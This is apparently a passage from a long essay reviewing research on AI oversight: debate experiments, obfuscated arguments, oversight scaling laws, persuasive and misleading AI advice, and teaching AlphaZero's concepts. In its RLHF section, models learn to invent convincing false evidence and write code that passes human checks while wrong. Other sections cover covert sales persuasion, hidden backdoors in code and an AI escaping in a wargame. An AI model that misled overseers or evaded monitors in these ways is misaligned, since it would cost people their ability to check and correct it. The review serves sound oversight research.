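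Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. That is a fairly easy test, since a consultant with a wrong answer misleads judges and nobody objects. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the judge lacked information in a hidden text, debate helped all but the weakest judge. When no text was hidden, debate helped one judge slightly, made no clear difference to another, and hurt both the weakest judge and the fourth, which was the same model as the debaters.

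In a more realistic version, the adviser argued for whichever answer it believed. On the text-only questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Under consultancy, the judges were as convinced by its wrong answers as by its right ones. Suppose such a judge accepts a share s of all the advice, right or wrong, from an adviser who is right with probability r. The judge's accuracy is then

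rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)

If the adviser is right 84% of the time (r = 0.84) and the judge accepts 90% of its advice (s = 0.9), the judge is right 77% of the time. Accepting everything would have made it right 84% of the time. Its occasional refusals lowered its accuracy because it refused good and bad advice at the same rate. When an opponent could respond to the adviser, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

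These tasks are closer to Prince's situation than the hidden stories are, because the judges had to assess reasoning. But the judges were models, and Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and judge a superhuman AI's arguments. The models had also learned in training to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. With a twenty-year forecast, the judge couldn't compare its success with and without help, so nobody would know whether the debate improved or worsened its decisions.

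### Results with newer models

By October 2026, researchers had run similar experiments with much stronger advisers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant and recruited 507 people for their human experiments. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges first said which statement they believed, then read a debate of three short turns a side, with no hidden text or verified quotations, and chose again.

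Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy, where it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The people in the debates started below chance (50%) because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic, and they finished only a little above chance. An accuracy of 58% is too low for an overseer to overrule anyone on a dangerous order.

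Carro and colleagues also ran a test that comes unusually close to measuring whether people understood what they had read. They asked some judges about a related matter that the debate hadn't covered. For example, a judge who had learned that supersonic airliners really flew should also get a question about a crash in 2000 right, but merely having picked the better debater wouldn't help. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the difference could easily be chance.

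Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted unequally. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than an incorrect minority did, even when the correct judges had felt more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels. Debate helped language models little as judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance.

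*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judges were scored on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the proposer alone in three of five model pairings, and made no difference in the other two. The scores improved mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

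In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic, treating the critic's objection as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

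Elasky and colleagues' design resembles warn-then-comply more than the debates do. Prince's order is the proposal, Cora is the critic, and Prince is the judge. A single critique without rebuttals gave most of the benefit, which suggests that one good warning might help as much as a long argument. Cora would easily meet the first condition, since she foresees harms that Prince misses. The second depends on Prince. A judge that can follow a failing example understands exactly why the program is wrong, but Prince can't simulate the valley to see whether the microbes die. Elasky and colleagues call it an untested hypothesis that their result carries over to subjects without such checks.

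### A chess player with lying advisers

The judges in those experiments had time to read a finished transcript. In a series of games on the forum LessWrong, a weak chess player had to act on advice as the position changed, and some of the advisers were lying. The organiser, who goes by Zane, described the first game in *Deception Chess*.

Alex, the player, had a rating equivalent to roughly 800 or 900 on the American chess federation's scale. The three advisers were rated about 1500 or 1600. Somebody else secretly assigned one adviser, Zane, to be honest and the other two to make Alex lose. Alex played against a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. On those rough ratings, Alex would usually lose to the program without help, and the advisers would usually beat it. Alex and the advisers discussed the moves online for two and a half hours.

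Alex won, but at the end he thought it 70% likely that one of the liars, aphyer, was the honest adviser. He had judged the moves instead of the advisers. He asked whether a proposed move left him better off than the alternatives, gave weight to unanimous advice, and avoided anything that looked risky. He found judging a move much easier than finding one, as Christiano would expect, but he doubted this would hold with a larger gap in ability.

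One episode shows that a warning can be true even when the adviser giving it means to deceive. Zane recommended moving the queen to the centre of the board. Aphyer thought this was the best move, so he made up a danger and warned Alex that the queen might get trapped there. Alex heeded the warning. A chess engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a possible disaster. Near the end, the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that he expected to win the game, but everyone else distrusted it because it looked like a trick.

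Alex didn't need to understand a whole plan to win, because he could look at the board after each exchange and see how he was doing. The warning about the queen was a forecast, and nobody in the conversation knew it was true. An engine could check it afterwards because the rules of chess are complete and the board is small, but there is no such engine for checking a forecast about a factory.

The game is weak evidence in either direction. Both liars spent the first half giving mostly good advice to earn trust, and the program then played so badly that aphyer never had a chance to do much damage. He thought he would quite likely have succeeded if the game had lasted another 15 moves. Zane later wrote that he organised only two games.

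### Flaws that nobody can find

The advisers in the chess game could at least say what was wrong with a bad move if they saw it. Debate depends on this ability, which lets a judge decide a long argument by checking one small part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation, the second disputes a single step that calls a library of existing code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A human can look up the installed version in a minute and settle the argument without understanding the rest.

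Debate works if the honest side knows which step to attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played every role, and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Christiano had helped propose debate, but he and Barnes had no fix and thought the problem might be an important limit on the method, according to BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post.

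The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever says there is a mistake somewhere, because anyone can say that about any long argument, including a correct one. If the judge always believed the objection, no long argument could win, but if the judge always required the objector to identify the faulty step, every obfuscated argument would win.

Writing the argument out in full wouldn't help much. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI to check may become far too long to write out in steps that a human can judge. Debaters therefore break a question into smaller ones and explore only some of them, but breaking it up creates an opportunity to hide a flaw.

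Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. The prover, Alice, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice must then choose one and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob never has to find the flaw, and wins if neither side can locate one.

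Suppose Alice argues that the factory is safe because each of its 100 seals will hold, but one will fail and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob estimates that each seal has a 99% chance of holding. To win, Alice has to point to a seal for which Bob's estimate is wrong, but they all look the same to her, so she loses.

The protocol can also reject true claims. If all 100 seals will hold, Bob's estimate of 99% for each is off by only one percentage point, which gives Alice almost nothing to attack. Yet 100 such estimates together still allow for a failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument unstable when such small adjustments change its conclusion, and Alice loses with an unstable argument even when she is right. She could win if the factory were designed so that the waste stays put as long as any 90 of the seals hold. At 99% each, Bob should expect one failure on average, so the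 chance of more than ten is at most about 9%, even if the seals' failures are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for idealised debaters, an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation. Three of the six researchers found and corrected an error in how an early version of the main theorem defined stability.

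They say that the protocol errs on the side of safety when it rejects an unstable argument, which is true if the argument is for going ahead. But if Cora is the prover and claims that the factory will kill forty people, rejecting a true but unstable argument means ignoring a true warning. Prince would do better to make someone prove that the factory is safe, though he would then turn down many harmless factories. Either way, he would judge only the smallest claims and get a verdict on the main one without having to understand the steps between them. He would still need to be able to judge those small claims, and he could not judge one about the property of microbes that only Cora can recognise.

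*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from a similar worry that a judge may be unable to follow a debate that grows too long, or to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's reasoning. It proposes that AI systems settle their disagreements through techniques borrowed from human mediation, in the hope that they will converge on the truth because it is the most efficient way to agree. A human would not have to catch a mistake. Prince would get an agreed answer, but would have even less of a role in finding any error that the systems shared.

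### Success as the gap in ability grows

Most of these experiments compare a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change with the size of the gap. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating E_O at some game and the stronger system has E_S, the overseer wins with probability

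1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. General ability differs from skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured how skill at each game rose with general ability. They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their model, skill stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once there is nothing more to gain, as in noughts and crosses.

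They matched weaker language models against stronger ones in four games, and estimated the overseer's success when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two stronger models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
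| Backdoor code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is the highest, but it is barely above the 50% that a coin toss would score. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

The estimates also assume the most favourable arrangement, in which a trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. The smaller gaps often help, but oversight has to succeed at every step. If each of four steps succeeds 85% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 52% of the time.

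Some details are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. The flaws that worked were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers.

The games were simple, and researchers told the models to play a deceptive part, so the figures aren't estimates of the odds for real systems. The games were also contests. A Prince who can't tell whether Cora is on his side faces a similar problem, but if Cora is honest, he has to understand someone who wants to be understood. None of the four games requires the overseer to understand the stronger system's reasoning, only to vote, choose or raise an alarm. In the wargame, which is about an imagined future, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. The same invented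 scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The score therefore depended partly on the third model's storytelling habits, which makes it less reliable than a score based on known outcomes.

### Whether human judgement still adds anything

An overseer who is worse than the AI on average can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this idea on the largest collection of safety-related judgement tasks so far, with 3,957 items and 416 human raters. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by an AI and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people judged each item, and the researchers used the most common answer as the human answer.

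The people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The mistakes of two AI models from different companies were more alike than those of a person and a model, so human judgement added something that a second AI didn't. However, the researchers had picked tasks on which models scored below 70%, so people would probably have less to add on most ordinary tasks.

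Shi and colleagues then gave the raters help from an AI. In one version, raters saw three candidate answers in random order with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected fewer of the model's errors, about 280 (20.6%) compared with about 500 (36.7%) for raters working alone. They did better on items the model already had right, where no correction was needed. A second kind of help, in which the AI split the task into parts and suggested answers, had a similar effect. Raters weren't randomly assigned to conditions in a way that would prove the help caused the change.

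Raters were often shown the right answer but failed to recognise it. On a set of questions about AI deception, when the model's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one. Most failed to assess claims that they could presumably read without difficulty.

The human contribution is useful only if somebody knows when to prefer it to the model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and the best rule for each still averaged 0.3 points below relying on whichever of the two was better. They trained these rules on items with known answers, which would not be available for twenty-year forecasts.

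Shi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish how human judgement will combine with a superhuman system's. They suggest testing help that shows people the evidence without the AI's verdict, and asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. Prince could easily do the second by writing down what he expects from the factory before Cora speaks. His guess about the soil would be worth little, but the note might show her that he was relying on the monthly well tests.

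## Experiments on misleading and persuasive AI advice

The judges in those experiments had a correct answer to find, but an overseer weighing a warning may not have one. If Prince has to weigh ten more kidney patients a year against 1,200 jobs, no experimenter can mark his decision right or wrong. Experimenters can still measure how much such a decision depends on presentation by giving people different versions of the same information and comparing their choices.

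### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration of framing effects, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

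Saving 200 people out of 600 means letting 400 die, so the two groups faced the same choice, but the change in wording reduced the share who preferred the certain outcome from 72% to 22%. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, cites a 1998 review of many such experiments that found the effect robust but moderate in size, so this 50-point drop is probably larger than most.

Everyone in the experiment understood what it meant for 400 people to die. So the wording of a warning could still sway Prince even if he understood every word.

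*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) looked at whether reading more weakens the effect of gain-loss framing. Students could open cards with further information before making a choice. When they opened no cards or only one, the wording shifted their choices by 19 percentage points. When they opened more, the wording made no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may already have been more careful. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so part of the gap could come from the topics.

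The researchers gave six language models similar choices and let them open up to four of seven cards. Opening cards rarely narrowed the gap between wordings to 10 points or less, and two of the models still had gaps of 28 to 66 points. If Cora were like those two, her advice might depend on how Prince had worded his question, even before she chose how to word her answer.

### Summaries that change the tone

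Prince will often read Cora's summary of something longer. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured how often AI summaries change the tone of the original. Four language models summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and another model classified each text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The tone changed in about 22% of cases, mostly to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. About 6% of the summaries leaned heavily on the beginning of the text.

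The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added an experiment on buying decisions with 70 participants. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, those who read an AI summary of a review said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the review itself. The paper describes the first group as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

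However, MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as negative reviews that a model had made positive. The experiment therefore shows how far a badly distorted summary can move people, but gives little evidence about a typical one. A summary that reverses a review is also false, whereas all four of Cora's sentences about kidney disease were true.

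Alessa and her co-authors tried 18 remedies. One of the best splits the text into three parts, summarises each in a third of the available words and joins the summaries. This helps when there is a text to divide, such as a review, but Cora's forecast cannot be divided this way.

### Steering by faint praise

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which persuasion relied mainly on selection and emphasis. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading language models. Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured.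 Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for detection.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
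| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing those books first in the chat made little difference, but instructing the models to persuade had a large effect. The order in which Cora presents her facts may therefore matter less than what she says about each one.

Salvi and colleagues classified the models' tactics. The models almost always described sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language, and often tailored the description to the customer. With the other books, they added caveats or gave a flat description. They rarely made things up. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the alternatives, and next most likely when it undersold them. Tailoring mattered less, and superlatives were so common that the researchers couldn't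 tell whether they helped. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are only associations, and some customers may have invited both more hedging and more persuasion.

Cora could do the same to the filter by giving Prince a full account of the jobs at the factory and then saying that a filter "might help in some cases, though results vary and installation can be disruptive". All of this could be true, and he might still never seriously consider the filter.

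Customers could later trade their book for a dollar, and those whom the model had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5 percentage points fewer of the persuaded customers wanted to keep theirs. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence of genuine conviction, but it might also mean that people didn't much mind which of several decent novels they got. Nobody in the experiment stood to lose more than a cheap book, and the books' real descriptions were easy to understand. A factory owner might examine a filter more carefully than a reader examines a rejected novel, but he would also find it harder to work out what the adviser had left out.

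### How approval can teach a model to mislead

The shop assistants had instructions to persuade. A model might also learn to persuade without being told to, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model produce answers that the second predicts people will rate highly.

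Suppose a model is right half the time and can't improve. People approve 80% of its right answers, 40% of its wrong answers when it states them plainly, and 65% of its wrong answers when it backs them with a confident quotation. Its overall approval rate is then 60% if it states its wrong answers plainly and 72.5% if it adds quotations to them. Training will favour the quotations, whether or not they are genuine. The model only has to repeat what has earned approval, which it can do without wishing to deceive or representing what the reader believes.

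Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages, trying two versions of the rating model, and another to write programs. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because the people they had watched usually checked programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer while able to see the passage, and 10 students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program.

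| Task | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' own tests even when it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

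A detector that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that researchers built to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programs. This matters for the hope of judging an AI's honesty from its internal activity, because a model might mislead people without any internal activity that resembles lying.

The main result is much weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the work and found two faults in the code for the question task. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and it never gave the passage to the rating model. The model being trained could not learn to answer correctly and was not rewarded for doing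 so, so it could only learn to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put both faults back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising ratings and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern therefore seems to depend partly on the older model. The team did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the original training had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems.

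In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said that cutting texts short is common in training, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose because real people don't have time to check long articles. I find the second point more persuasive, since an overseer who rates warnings about soil can't see the evidence behind them either. But Cora can see that evidence, while the model in the experiment mostly couldn't see the passage. The case closest to hers is a well-informed model that learns from uninformed ratings. The repeat experiments don't show what such a model would learn, because they always changed what the model and the raters could see together.

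Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is plausible, and they say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. But the 2024 experiment shows only that a model may learn to mislead when it has no way to learn the truth, and later work has not confirmed that ordinary training has the same effect.

### Persuasion by more facts

Current models can be very persuasive when asked to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of them from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public. In three of their four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't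 told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared each change in rating with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
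| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached in two four-hour sessions, in which they practised with the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The gain from coaching was small enough that it could have been chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies was reliably better than the average AI. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

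In a fourth study, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a real £1 bonus to the charity, and an AI did the same. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When they forced the AI to write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

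Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far people's views shifted, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

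Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If each true claim adds something, a long warning informs Prince. If he only counts claims, 37 of them would impress him equally whether or not they bore on the danger.

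This looks different from the shop assistant's hedging because it influences people by adding information. But every persuader in these studies argued for one side, so the facts were selected too. Researchers could separate the effect of the facts from the effect of their selection by letting the same person hear an equally long case for the other side. If much of the shift remained, the facts themselves would have caused it. The debate experiments came close to this, but they used questions with known answers, where the side arguing for the truth gained more from being persuasive.

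Prince could copy the short-message condition and limit Cora to 12 claims per warning. Her warnings would no longer persuade him by sheer quantity, and he might have time to check some of the claims. She would have to leave out 25 of the 37, and her choice of which to omit would matter more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new choice about donating. Such fading would be reassuring for political opinions, which people can revise before they next vote. It would help Prince less, because he confirms an order once and the factory may be running by the afternoon.

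All the policies were ones the public could discuss. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the policy (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points), which might suggest that ignorance makes people easier to persuade. But even the least informed participants knew roughly what the words meant, so I don't think the trend can be extended to a warning about the unnamed property of soil microbes. Without the concepts, Prince might find most of Cora's claims meaningless and give them little weight, or he might judge them only by their number and her confidence and give them far too much. These experiments can't show which, because the participants never faced a subject they couldn't understand and the researchers measured changes of opinion that had no correct size.

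### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

The bookshop experiment tested whether warning people about the adviser would help. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with both, most people failed to identify the books the assistant had favoured. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels gave people information about a book but didn't help them notice that the conversation was a sales pitch.

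Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a fuller disclosure than an AI label on 1,500 British adults. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that was instructed to argue for one of 60 policies using facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Three groups used the same chatbot but were told different things about it. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, the kind of notice that European law now favours. The third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

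People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a notice, 13.1 points with the plain label, and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label probably failed because 98–99% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, but they weren't noticeably angrier.

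Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the notice worked, because people who saw the chatbot's aim also saw its method and the order to conceal it. They tested one chatbot, on policies where earlier chatbots had been persuasive. The test covered a single conversation, so the protection might wear off as people get used to such notices. The notice protects people only if whoever runs the chatbot tells the truth about its instructions. Comparison with the bookshop experiment suggests that people defend themselves better when they know what an adviser will argue for and how, but the experiments differ in so many ways that the contrast might have another cause.

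Cora could likewise tell Prince beforehand that she will argue for the filter. But if training on people's approval had given her a habit of slanted wording, there would be no instruction to show him.

Disclosure may also weaken a warning that people should heed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's views moved, but on a policy question nobody can say how far they should have moved. Suppose Prince's support for the filter starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and he will install it only if his support rises above 50. If Cora's argument moved him as much as the chatbot's moved the average person, he would reach about 53 without the disclosure and about 46 with it. The disclosure would therefore stop him from installing the filter, which would protect him if her argument was bad but harm the town if it was good.

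## Experiments on making AI reasoning easier to follow

If Prince learns that Cora is arguing for the filter, he may discount her advice whether it is good or bad. He would do better if he could follow her reasons. Researchers have tried to make AI reasoning easier to follow by teaching people ideas that an AI discovered for itself and by training AI systems to reason in ways that people can check.

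These experiments have different aims, which are easy to confuse. Suppose Cora gives Prince a page of plain English that predicts the forty deaths from the way groundwater flows. The page is legible because any chemist could follow it. But if her forecast really came from a pattern in thousands of soil records, the page is not faithful to how she reached it. A chemist who found a mistake about groundwater might then persuade Prince to ignore a warning that was true for other reasons. Even a legible, faithful page wouldn't help Prince if he skimmed it and went away planning to test the wells.

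### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for chess ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

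They assumed that the program's neural network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares the line of play it expects to follow with other, worse lines. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity t moves into the better line, and z⁻ₜ its activity t moves into a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction v with

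v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

so that the better line always has at least as much of the concept as the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most of the entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. None of this requires a person to name the concept. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

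The method produced many candidate concepts, some of which were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them by trying to teach each one to a pupil, a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. Before this teaching, the pupil chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time on positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Pupils improved more on a concept when trained on positions that illustrated it than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

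This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could explain them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. About 1.7% of the original candidates passed both filters.

No person took part in that stage, so the 97.6% failure rate doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn. Schut and colleagues attribute the rate to their strict rule for choosing the pupil. They could discard any concept that failed the test and teach the others, but Cora can't, because she has to explain whichever concept the harm depends on.

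Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
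|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero reaches the same square a move later, after using the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. White later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces, which is good for White only because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Without that advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and solved two of four afterwards.

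Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because only four people took part. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers also trained the AI pupil on random positions to check for general learning, but they had no similar comparison for the grandmasters. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. They misjudged the right idea, as Prince might if he understood Cora's forecast but didn't believe it.

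The study suggests a way for Cora to explain the property of soil microbes that has no name. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, so they taught by example. Cora could show a soil scientist records from valleys where the soil later changed and valleys where it didn't, then ask for predictions about new valleys. If the scientist predicted well, Prince would have a human adviser who recognised some of what Cora recognises.

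That would be harder than teaching chess, because AlphaZero can supply a good answer for any position, while Cora would need records of enough valleys where people already knew the outcome. The pupils in the study were among the best players in the world, and they still solved only 47% of the puzzles. That is far better than guessing in chess, where most positions allow dozens of moves, but a soil scientist who was right 47% of the time about whether a factory was dangerous would do no better than a coin flip.

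### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

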